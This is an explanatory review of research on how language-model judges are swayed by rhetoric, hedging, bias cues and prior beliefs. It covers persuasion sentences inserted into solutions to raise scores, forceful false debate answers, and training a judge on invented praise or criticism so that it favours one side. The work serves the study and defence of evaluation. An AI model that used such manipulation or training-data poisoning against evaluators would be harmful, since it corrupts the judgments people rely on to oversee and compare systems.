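Appeals to pity and to majority opinion lowered scores on average. The effect of persuasion also varied by judge. Hwang and colleagues say that all the judges were vulnerable, but GPT-4o raised its score in only 14 of its 42 cases and usually lowered it, with an average change of −0.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the four judges, gave the largest increases.

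The four judges gave faulty solutions an average of about 3.5 out of 5 even before any persuasion was added. Some of this may be fair partial credit, since a solution can contain one arithmetic slip and otherwise be well reasoned. But a 3% increase on 3.5 is only about a tenth of a point, so the mathematical errors the judges overlooked probably affected their scores more than the rhetoric did. This fits the claim that judges do not check carefully better than the claim that they reward rhetoric.

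Hwang and colleagues also had one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, compare pairs of solutions. Without persuasion, solution A won 36% of comparisons, solution B won 41%, and 23% were ties. Adding an appeal to the judge's past verdicts to solution A raised A's share to 42%, but B's share fell only to 40.5%, so nearly all of A's net gain came from ties. The totals can't rule out that some verdicts switched from B to A, but the change looks more like tie-breaking.

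The added sentences also make new statements, some of which would be relevant if they were true, such as a report that an expert has checked the solution. The earlier speed-limit example rewords the same premises, while most of these additions are closer to a note to the examiner at the bottom of the page. They are a good test of whether someone can manipulate a judge, which also depends on whether warning the judge helps, but a weaker test of whether eloquent reasoning seems more logical than plain reasoning.

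### A plain truth against a forceful falsehood

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) compared true answers with false ones, using questions from TruthfulQA that were designed to attract common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in neutral language, a second defended a false answer forcefully and without admitting doubt, and a third chose between them. The researchers tested five small open models and raised the word limit for both answers from 30 to 300 in steps of 30.

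They counted how often the judge chose the false answer, but gave more weight to confident choices. The judge rated its own confidence from 1 to 5, which they converted to a fraction. They also calculated the probability that the model would write "Answer A" or "Answer B" as its final verdict, scaled the two to add up to one, and took the larger. Multiplying the two measures gives the confidence $c_i$ for question $i$. A judge that reports 4 out of 5 and has a probability of 0.92 gets $0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.736$. The confidence-weighted persuasion override rate is then

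$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{judge chose the false answer to question } i]\; c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose a judge answers three questions correctly with confidence 0.4 each and one wrongly with confidence 0.8. Its ordinary error rate is 25%, but its weighted rate is $0.8 / 2.0 = 40\%$. A rate above the ordinary error rate means that the judge is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

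For most of the models, the rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out details the judge needs, while longer ones give the persuasive side more room for emotional language. Above 120 words, Mistral 7B's rate climbed again, while Phi-4 14B's stayed fairly low. The rate did not rise steadily with length, which it should have done if more room for rhetoric always helped the false side.

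Despite its name, the measure doesn't identify overrides in the sense used here. The true answer was always neutral and the false answer always forceful, so the experiment doesn't show what the judge would have chosen if both had been neutral. A small model may have learned a common misconception as fact and choose it however it is worded. Separating this explanation from the effect of rhetoric would require repeating the test with a neutral falsehood, and ideally with a forceful truth as well, to give the same four combinations as the speed-limit table. The experiment shows that small models make confident mistakes when they compare a truth with a falsehood, but not how many of those mistakes are due to rhetoric.

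### Newer judges often punish rhetoric

The view assumes that rhetorical cues raise a text's score. A 2024 catalogue of judge biases and an October 2026 rerun of its tests suggest that this was more true of early judges than of current ones.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, compiled the catalogue, called CALM, of twelve biases, including the order of the answers, majority opinion and a judge's preference for its own writing. Four concern rhetoric: a preference for longer answers, trust in citations, sensitivity to emotional tone, and failure to notice broken reasoning. To test for a bias, they show the judge a pair of answers, then show it the pair again with one feature changed. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Because verdicts sometimes change even when the answers don't, they also measure a consistency rate, the share that stay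 the same when the same pair is shown again unchanged.

ChatGPT repeated 91% of its verdicts on unchanged pairs of answers, but only 66% after one answer gained an invented citation. Emotional tone affected all six judges in the study. They repeated at least 97% of their verdicts on unchanged pairs of this type, but only 65% to 80% when one answer became cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. These rates measure how much a cue affects verdicts, not whether it helps or hurts an answer. Ye and colleagues found that some judges favored longer answers and others favored shorter ones, and that emotional language generally counted against an answer.

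In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) put each cue sometimes on the better answer and sometimes on the worse one to show the direction of its effect. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original study, and five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer, with the median of the five for the 2026 judges.

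| Cue | Judge | No cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| | 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| | 2026 judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| | 2026 judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved as the view predicts for padding and citations, which both made it more likely to choose an answer, whether that answer was better or worse. The 2026 judges were less likely to choose an answer with padding, an invented citation or an emotional tone, so $\beta$ is now negative for these cues. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer barely affected their choices.

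The effects are large enough that they could still support a revised view, that judges rely heavily on wording but now favor a different style. Rewriting the better answer in emotional language made the 2026 judges choose the worse answer 70% of the time. Sad, angry and fearful rewrites had the most effect, and cheerful ones had somewhat less.

The test answers make these results less alarming than they seem. In the tests of padding and tone, both answers reach the correct result. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the worse one to be just as correct and complete but less clear and coherent, so some of the worse answers use chatty slang or pompous language. A judge choosing between a slangy answer and a fearful one is mostly comparing two bad styles, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that rewriting an answer to be emotional may itself make it less clear. The citations were all fake and some were implausible,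 so marking an answer down for a reference that looks invented could be good judgment. A test with real citations would show whether the judges distrust references in general.

The catalogue's test for overlooked fallacies does vary the reasoning. The experimenters add errors to the reasoning of the better answer, so a good judge should switch to the other one. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched in only 62% of cases, but the 2026 judges did so in 89% to 97%, even though GPT-4-Turbo had originally written the answer they rejected to be clearer and more coherent. The 2026 judges therefore seem to take soundness into account, at least when the errors are fairly obvious. The test doesn't show whether confident or eloquent wording would have hidden the errors, because the experimenters didn't add any such wording to the flawed answers.

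Explanations with little rhetoric can also mislead judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test of judges that evaluate answers to questions about images. The answers came with explanations written using 41 techniques, and three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained. The raters agreed closely about which techniques were the most rhetorical, but their ratings had almost no correlation (0.04 at most) with how much a technique misled the judges. In that setting, a calm, plausible explanation could mislead the judges as much as a dramatic one, and removing the rhetoric would not have solved the problem.

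## The view that judges follow content and style decides only close cases

On this view, capable judges respond mainly to whether a text is correct and relevant, and wording matters only when two texts are about equally good. Proponents accept that researchers can get a judge to prefer confident prose, but argue that many reported effects are small, appear only in pairwise judging, or come from badly written test items. They add that the preference for length reverses between model families, which a general preference for rhetoric would not do.

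On this view, the weight on soundness in the previous section's equation, $\alpha$, is much larger than the weight on rhetoric, $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.1, and let $S$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R$ be 1 for confident wording and 0 for hedged wording. A correct but hedged answer scores 10 and a confident wrong answer scores 0.1, so confident wording never makes a wrong answer beat a correct one. But a correct and confident answer scores 10.1, so it beats the correct hedged answer every time if there is little random noise. A judge that gives whole-number marks would give both correct answers 10.

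A judge can therefore prefer confident wording in nearly every tie even if $\beta$ is tiny, so only testing whether style overrides content can distinguish this view from the previous one.

### The dispute over hedging

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the EMBER benchmark, which tests whether judges mark answers down for sounding unsure. One part contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. GPT-4o made two more versions of each answer, one with an expression of confidence ("I am confident that") and one with a hedge ("I'm not sure, but"), and people checked that the new versions sounded natural. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and ruled that version correct or incorrect. In the other part, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response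 to each of 823 instructions, with no reference answer.

The table gives the share of correct answers that each judge accepted in plain and hedged form. The last column gives the share of pairwise comparisons in which the judge chose the correct response when both were plain, but chose the wrong one after a hedge was added to the correct one.

| Judge | GPT-4's answers, plain / hedged | Bing's answers, plain / hedged | Right verdicts that became wrong |
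|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 92.4% / 66.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% / 91.8% | 94.6% / 93.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.4% | 77.6% / 75.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 87.6% / 86.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 88.9% / 82.3% | 5.3% |

The last column counts overrides. Random variation can't explain them, because at most 0.3% of verdicts moved the other way. They were common in the weaker judges and fairly rare in the two strongest, which is consistent with the view, since it is about capable judges. The pointwise results fit the view less well. GPT-4o rejected far more correct answers when they were hedged, while the older GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed. Hedging barely affected nine human judges, who each assessed one version of the same 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

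EMBER also supports the earlier suggestion that judges penalize hedging more than they reward bold claims. When the correct response was hedged, all five judges chose the wrong response less often if it expressed confidence than if it was plain.

In a more realistic test, Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both, one or neither could be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when its responses were plain and 22.8% when they were hedged. This drop of 36 points is about twice the same judge's 16.5-point drop in the test where exactly one response was correct. The larger drop is consistent with hedging mostly deciding ties, though the two tests used different responses.

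### A penalty that mostly disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, set out to extend this finding to other languages. In their pilot of 80 answers to five questions, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 95% of the correct answers when they were assertive but only 60% when they were hedged. If the pilot was balanced like the final test, those rates correspond to 19 and 12 out of 20 answers.

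When they read through the errors, they found that some of the test sentences were at fault, particularly several Hindi ones that were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. They wrote simpler sentences, added automatic quality checks, and expanded the test to 320 questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer had an assertive and a hedged version, for a total of 5,120 items.

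The pointwise penalty then disappeared. GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten pointwise errors came from a question whose supposedly wrong answer was "Luna", another name for the Moon.

The pairwise results were very different. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
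|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows match the example with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$ almost perfectly. The judge nearly always chose the more assertive of two correct answers, and assertive wording overrode correctness in only two of 1,280 comparisons. The middle row does not fit. The same small bonus for assertiveness should also have decided most pairs of wrong answers, but the judge declared a tie in 89% of them, so it was able to declare ties.

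One explanation is that the judge was comparing each answer with the reference. An assertive correct answer matches a short reference more closely than a hedged one does, while a wrong answer doesn't match it whether hedged or assertive. Datta and Baitalik suggest something similar, so they don't claim to have found a general bias against hedging. A plain "Paris" is also arguably a slightly better answer than "I think it's Paris" when the judge knows that Paris is right.

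The repair doesn't show that EMBER's results are an artefact too. EMBER is entirely in English, so bad Hindi can't account for its results. Datta and Baitalik present their work as a complement to EMBER. The two studies share no judges, and their hedges differ in strength, since "I think" and "probably" express less doubt than "I'm not sure". One of EMBER's sample hedges, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", sounds almost like a refusal.

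EMBER's answers were also harder to mark. In one example, the reference dates the association of jelly beans with Easter to the 1930s, while the answer dates it to the early 20th century. People counted this as correct, but a judge could reasonably be unsure, and a hedge might then lead it to reject the answer. Close cases like this might explain some of EMBER's pointwise penalty. That explanation is much less plausible for Llama-3-8B, which rejected about half of GPT-4's correct answers once they were hedged.

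### Why pairwise judging magnifies small differences

A pairwise verdict depends only on which text the judge rates higher, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one. When the judge scores each text separately, a tiny advantage often doesn't show because both texts get the same score. This would explain why restyling flipped far more pairwise preferences than scored ones in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments.

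*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of judging pairs of responses, scoring each response separately and comparing the two directly. In 319 adversarial pairs, one response followed the user's instruction and the other looked good but did not. Judges did better on these pairs with separate scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the right response 52% of the time with separate scores and 36% in direct comparison, which is worse than guessing. The gap was smaller for better judges, at 78% and 68% for GPT-4o-mini and 88% and 86% for GPT-4o. On 1,131 ordinary pairs, direct comparison did better. GPT-4o agreed with human verdicts 69% of the time in direct comparison and 52% with separate scores.

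Rounding can't be the whole explanation. For the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so a small advantage could still show. They suspect that a direct comparison draws a judge towards whatever differs most visibly. They also had judges list the strengths and weaknesses of each response before choosing. The researchers then read 100 of the explanations that led to a wrong choice, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose.

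Some of these "wrong" choices are debatable, however. One task was to write a witty headline about a study finding that eating spinach can increase intelligence. The human-preferred headline was a question about whether spinach was the new brain food "or just another leafy green". The judge preferred a headline that began "Spinach It To Win" and then stated the finding. The judge's choice seems to summarize the study at least as well, and defenders of this view complain about faulty test items of this kind.

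Direct comparison also reveals small differences in quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a 2026 paper, compares separate scoring with pairwise judging on the same pairs of responses. Separate scores were tied in 59.8% of pairs, and pairwise verdicts in 3.9%. With pairwise judging, a measure of how well the judge picked out the better response rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. A developer who switches to separate scores to avoid stylistic tie-breaks may therefore lose information about quality.

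*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise found pairwise verdicts more reliable than rubric scores, though a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Reliability here means that repeated measurements agree, so a reliable judge can still be biased. GPT-4o-mini's preference for assertive answers, for example, was extremely reliable. Scoring answers separately doesn't remove every effect of style either, since confident wording also raised average marks in the peer-review rewriting experiment.

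### Judging without a reference answer

Datta and Baitalik gave GPT-4o-mini the correct answer in all of their tests, so it only had to check whether a short sentence agreed with that answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends supplying a reference so that the verdict rests on whether an answer is true instead of whether it is plausible. EMBER shows that a reference is not always enough, since GPT-4o had one and still rejected many hedged answers.

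Arguments rarely come with a reference. A judge has to work out for itself how well the premises support the conclusion, and it may miss a difference that is really there. Let $\Delta \hat{S}$ be the advantage in soundness that the judge detects in the better text, and $\Delta R$ the rhetorical advantage of the worse one. Leaving out noise, an override occurs when

$$\beta \, \Delta R > \alpha \, \Delta \hat{S}$$

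If the judge does not detect the flaw, $\Delta \hat{S}$ is zero and any rhetorical advantage will decide the result, however large $\alpha$ is. A judge that overlooks the importance of comparison streets will treat the sound and fallacious speed-limit arguments as a close case, although the sound one is much better.

This is the main difficulty in applying the hedging results to arguments. The claim that style decides only close cases is reassuring if "close" means that the answers are equal in quality, but much less so if it means that the judge can't tell which is better. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested had no reference answer, and assertive wording sometimes led them to choose the worse answer, mainly when that answer had fewer faults. Datta and Baitalik compared only right answers with wrong ones and did not test answers of intermediate quality.

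A better test would vary how much the two texts differ in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes such a design for answers that display citations. In some pairs the content is equivalent, and in others both answers reach the same correct result but one supports it more completely. A similar design for arguments could show how large a flaw has to be before a judge stops preferring the more confident text.

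### Relevance, references and confident tone

Some early evidence for this view comes from questions with no agreed answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and web pages arguing for each side. A model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", then answered the question using only those two texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

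They then had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the text more confident left the win rate about the same or lowered it, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Among the unedited paragraphs, those more similar to the question also tended to have higher win rates for every model except GPT-4.

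These results are evidence against a general preference for authoritative prose, but they don't show that the models followed good reasoning. A sentence saying that a text is relevant adds no evidence, so relevance was itself a superficial cue in this case. The models were also answering questions, not rating arguments. When Wan and colleagues asked them to rate how convincing a single paragraph was, the ratings were only weakly related to the win rates.

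Later findings are mixed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares human and model judgments of whether a reply would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion. The eight models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic of the original post, much as Wan's models had. Confident delivery swayed the models less than it swayed people, but the models responded more than people did to formatting and other stylistic markers. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were more likely to accept an objection to an answer when the objection contained more reasoning, but a casual, assertive objection could be more persuasive than one with explicit reasoning.

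In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use relevant information that they can recognize. They presented two sources that disagreed, one with a better record of past accuracy, then swapped the records and measured how much each model's choices changed. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time and always switched sides. Swapping the records shifted GPT-5.4's choices by only 6 percentage points, but varying whether the reports rested on independent evidence shifted them by 70.

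Changing the order of the text, which has no bearing on the truth, shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.2 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 44. GPT-6 Sol therefore behaves much as this view predicts, but some other models identify a good reason and do not use it when they choose. Zhang and colleagues did not vary confidence or eloquence in these tests.

### Better arguments or better advocates

Court cases that divide senior judges are close by design, so they are a good place to ask what decides a close case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 split appeal decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Models in 20 configurations then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side. For two advocates that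 won $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests, they defined a judge's persuadability as

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Because each advocate argued for both sides at random, a judge that considered only the facts and the law should score about 0. For the most unequal pair of advocates, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, meaning the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

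Advocates might win by finding better legal points or by presenting the same points better. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half of their submissions with a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should narrow the gap between them and stronger advocates. Average persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 configurations, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

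They also had an advocate with the summary argue against the same model without it. Across four judges, GPT-4o won 56% to 68% of these contests when it had the summary, and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, although only one result was significant on its own. The same model wrote both arguments, so content made some difference.

Fluency may not explain the rest of the gap between advocates. A capable model may think of the real arguments without help, and one that has them must still choose what to emphasize. GPT-5.1 based its main argument on the wording of the law in 35% of its submissions, compared with 14% for GPT-4o, and submissions of that kind won more often. The summary might not remove this difference in content. Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some part, but they can't say how large a part compared with rhetorical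 form.

Human ratings did not provide a clear standard for checking the model judges. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, where the model judges consistently placed it.

A judge can also be hard to persuade without following the content. GPT-5-nano, set to minimal reasoning, was among the judges least affected by the choice of advocate. But when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict in 58% of cases. The large proprietary models changed theirs in 11% to 18%. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, since those models didn't always reach the same verdict even when they saw no arguments.

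## The view that judges reward conclusions they already believe

On this view, the main threat to judging logic is the prior-belief effect, in which models give higher marks to arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Here, a model "believes" a claim only in the sense that it asserts the claim when asked. A judge that has already made up its mind is hard to persuade, whether the arguments are good or bad.

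A judge that prefers conclusions it already believes can appear to be responding to style, liking a calm tone or disliking a forceful one. This is because people tend to state accepted facts calmly and with authority, while experimenters often put falsehoods in forceful language, as Agarwal and Khanna did in their debates. The question of whether belief or style explains a judgment also arises with human audiences. Earlier studies of online debates had found that debaters' language helps to change readers' minds, and Durmus and Cardie (2019) examined the role of readers' prior beliefs in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*.

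The earlier equation for a judge's score needs one more term:

$$\text{score} = \alpha S + \beta R + \gamma B + \varepsilon$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the judge already accepts the conclusion and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the weight the judge gives to $B$. People who hold this view think that $\gamma$ is large, and that experimenters who let $R$ and $B$ vary together have mistaken some of $\gamma$ for $\beta$.

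### Belief bias in people

Psychologists call the human version belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short arguments, most inside passages written like news articles. The students had to assume everything they read was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed.

The premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Nearly everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this does not follow, because the premises could still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. The table gives the share of students who accepted each kind of conclusion.

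| Argument | Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid | Believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises, but validity still affected their answers when the conclusion was unbelievable. For the third experiment, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed, but students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

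Some students thought aloud as they worked. Those who mentioned only the conclusion relied on their beliefs most often. They accepted 73% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 54% for students who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion. Students who relied on their beliefs also tended to defend their answers with irrelevant information, which Evans and colleagues interpret as partly rationalization.

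Students' beliefs influenced their judgments of invalid arguments more than their judgments of valid ones. One possible reason is that people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, but the records of students thinking aloud gave this little support. Another is that the premises of these invalid arguments did not contradict the conclusion, so students may have felt free to go with their beliefs. The materials could also be responsible, since a separate group of students found the believable conclusions very believable but the unbelievable ones only mildly unbelievable. Psychologists later disagreed about whether belief affects people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments or only how readily they say "valid". Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) addressed that dispute in a meta-analysis, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*.

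### The same test on language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, ran a similar test on ten open models, using 1,280 syllogisms whose conclusions were true or false in the real world. The table shows acceptance rates for two of the models, converted from the paper's accuracy figures. The models answered without reasoning step by step.

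| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 97% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 61% |
| Invalid | True | 33% | 9% |
| Invalid | False | 2% | 3% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues summarize the effect of belief in one number. If $A$ is the accuracy on each kind of argument, the content effect is

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right]$$

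The score is 0 if belief makes no difference to the judgment and 1 if belief alone determines it. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.21, and both scored much lower when they reasoned step by step first. The same calculation gives 0.39 to 0.65 for the 1983 students.

The models' main error was rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, while the students' was accepting invalid arguments with believable ones. The difference may be due to the materials, because "Some dogs are cats" is much harder to accept than "Some cigarettes are not addictive".

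Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, over the arguments it classified as valid, then subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. The difference is a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way. In the two models in the table, the validity and truth directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for validity and a control concept built from the same vocabulary. Adding the truth direction to a model's activations could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid". Across the ten models, those with more similar validity and truth directions also had larger content effects.

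Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that current models are better at following logical form than at judging plausibility, the opposite of the human pattern. But the organizers of a 2026 task on the problem at SemEval, a series of competitions for language researchers, wrote that the problem still had no fully effective solution.

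Models can also fail to set their beliefs aside when told to take something as given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had judges mark answers against a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at applying the supplied reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference. When the replacement was the judge's own mistaken answer, accuracy hardly changed. Some rejections are excusable because the replacements were random and could be absurd enough to look like misprints. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points instead of 49.

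This weakens the earlier proposal to tell a judge to assume the premises are true and rate only how well they support the conclusion, because some judges may not be able to do that. GPT-5 probably could, since its accuracy on the same science questions fell by only about two points.

### Persuasiveness ratings that follow belief

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, measured how prior beliefs affect ratings of persuasiveness. They assembled 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, which they classed as misinformation, harmful claims or matters of opinion, and tested 15 models as judges. The simplest items were pairs of unsupported assertions that differed only by a negation. One model rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6. Human raters gave both 1, since neither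 sentence offers a reason to change one's mind.

Every model showed this gap. For harmful claims, the average gap was 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.5 for DeepSeek v3.2. The largest average gap was 3.4 points, when versions of the open model Tulu-3 rated misinformation. These are large effects on a scale that spans only six points. Confident wording generally had a smaller effect in the peer-review experiment, but that experiment used different models and a different task.

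The models also scored bare assertions they agreed with at 6 or 7, and well-crafted arguments for the other side at 1 or 2. The gap for harmful claims and misinformation persisted across four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. Telling the judge to set agreement aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. Ambiguity in what the judge was asked therefore can't fully explain the gap.

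Zahraei and colleagues then examined the explanations that eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 88% of these failures, the model noted that the assertion had no evidence but still gave it a high score. One model gave a 6 to the claim that you cannot tell a person's sexual orientation from how they look or act. It called the claim a "generally accepted truth" while acknowledging that it lacked supporting evidence. In another 11%, the model credited the assertion with vague expert support, and in 1% it invented specific studies. Judges in Jeong and colleagues' tests also identified weaknesses but didn't act on them.

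Three further tests used 200 claims and seven models. Judges checked claims against a supplied document that supported them, graded essays that were equally well written but reached different conclusions, and scored two debaters whose speeches had the same structure. A judge asked about persuasiveness may be predicting which sentence more readers would agree with, but that explanation is harder to apply to these tests. The table covers the four models with published figures for all three tests.

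| Judge | Rate at which belief prevailed over the document (misinformation) | Change in score of a good essay with a harmful conclusion | Advantage of the true side in debate (harmful claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | −3.40 | +2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | −2.76 | +2.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | −0.24 | +0.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 19% | −0.76 | +0.36 |

Llama-3.1-8B nearly always followed its own belief rather than the document but hardly penalized the essays, so a judge's resistance to the effect in one task does not reliably predict its resistance in another. Asking for explicit reasoning increased the effect in 40% of conditions.

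A low score for a harmful claim can come from a learned aversion to the topic as well as from disbelief. Gemma-2-9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" 7 out of 7, but gave the same sentence about white people 1 because it "perpetuates racism". The model has probably learned to associate such wording with racist texts, rather than to believe that white people should not own property. One safety training set that Zahraei and colleagues examined has 42 examples of claims of white superiority for a model to refuse, and none of Black superiority.

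### The experiment with an invented person

The best defence of these judges is that they are responding to whether the conclusion is true, and logic partly supports this. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so a judge that correctly identifies a conclusion as false can infer that the argument is unsound, even if it can't find the flaw.

Zahraei and colleagues answered this defence using a fictional person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They trained one copy of OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 criticizing him, then had each rate arguments about him. Training on praise raised the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6 and lowered the scores for strong arguments against him from 7 to 1. Training on criticism raised the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7. Greater accuracy can't explain these changes, because there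 are no facts about Anvik. A general tendency to give higher or lower scores can't explain them either, because ratings moved in opposite directions depending on the training.

Shifts of five or six points were the extreme cases, and the reported averages were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. Some starting scores are also strange. The model gave 7 to "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" before it had learned anything about Anvik, so belief about him was not the only influence on its ratings. The training was also much more repetitive than usual, with 40 passes through the praise and up to 500 through the criticism.

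The scores aren't justified even if the thousand documents are evidence for the model's belief and would lead a person to think well of Anvik too. The sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" contains no more reasoning after the training than before it. The experiment also shows that a judge's verdicts can follow its training data whether or not the data are true. A company that trained a judge on flattering documents about itself could expect the judge to favour arguments on its side.

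### Where in training the gap grows

Tulu-3 is useful for studying where the effect comes from because its developers released versions from successive training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it earns rewards for answers that a program verifies as correct. The table gives the gap between negated and original claims, averaged over the four prompts and calculated from Zahraei and colleagues' results.

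| After this stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| DPO | 2.40 | 3.24 |
| Verifiable rewards | 2.41 | 3.17 |

Most of the gap was already there after the first stage. DPO increased it by about a third for misinformation, and the last stage barely changed it. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the data and not the training method, because it persists through all three stages. That doesn't quite follow, since each stage changed both the data and the method. Testing their conclusion would require training with DPO on different preference pairs.

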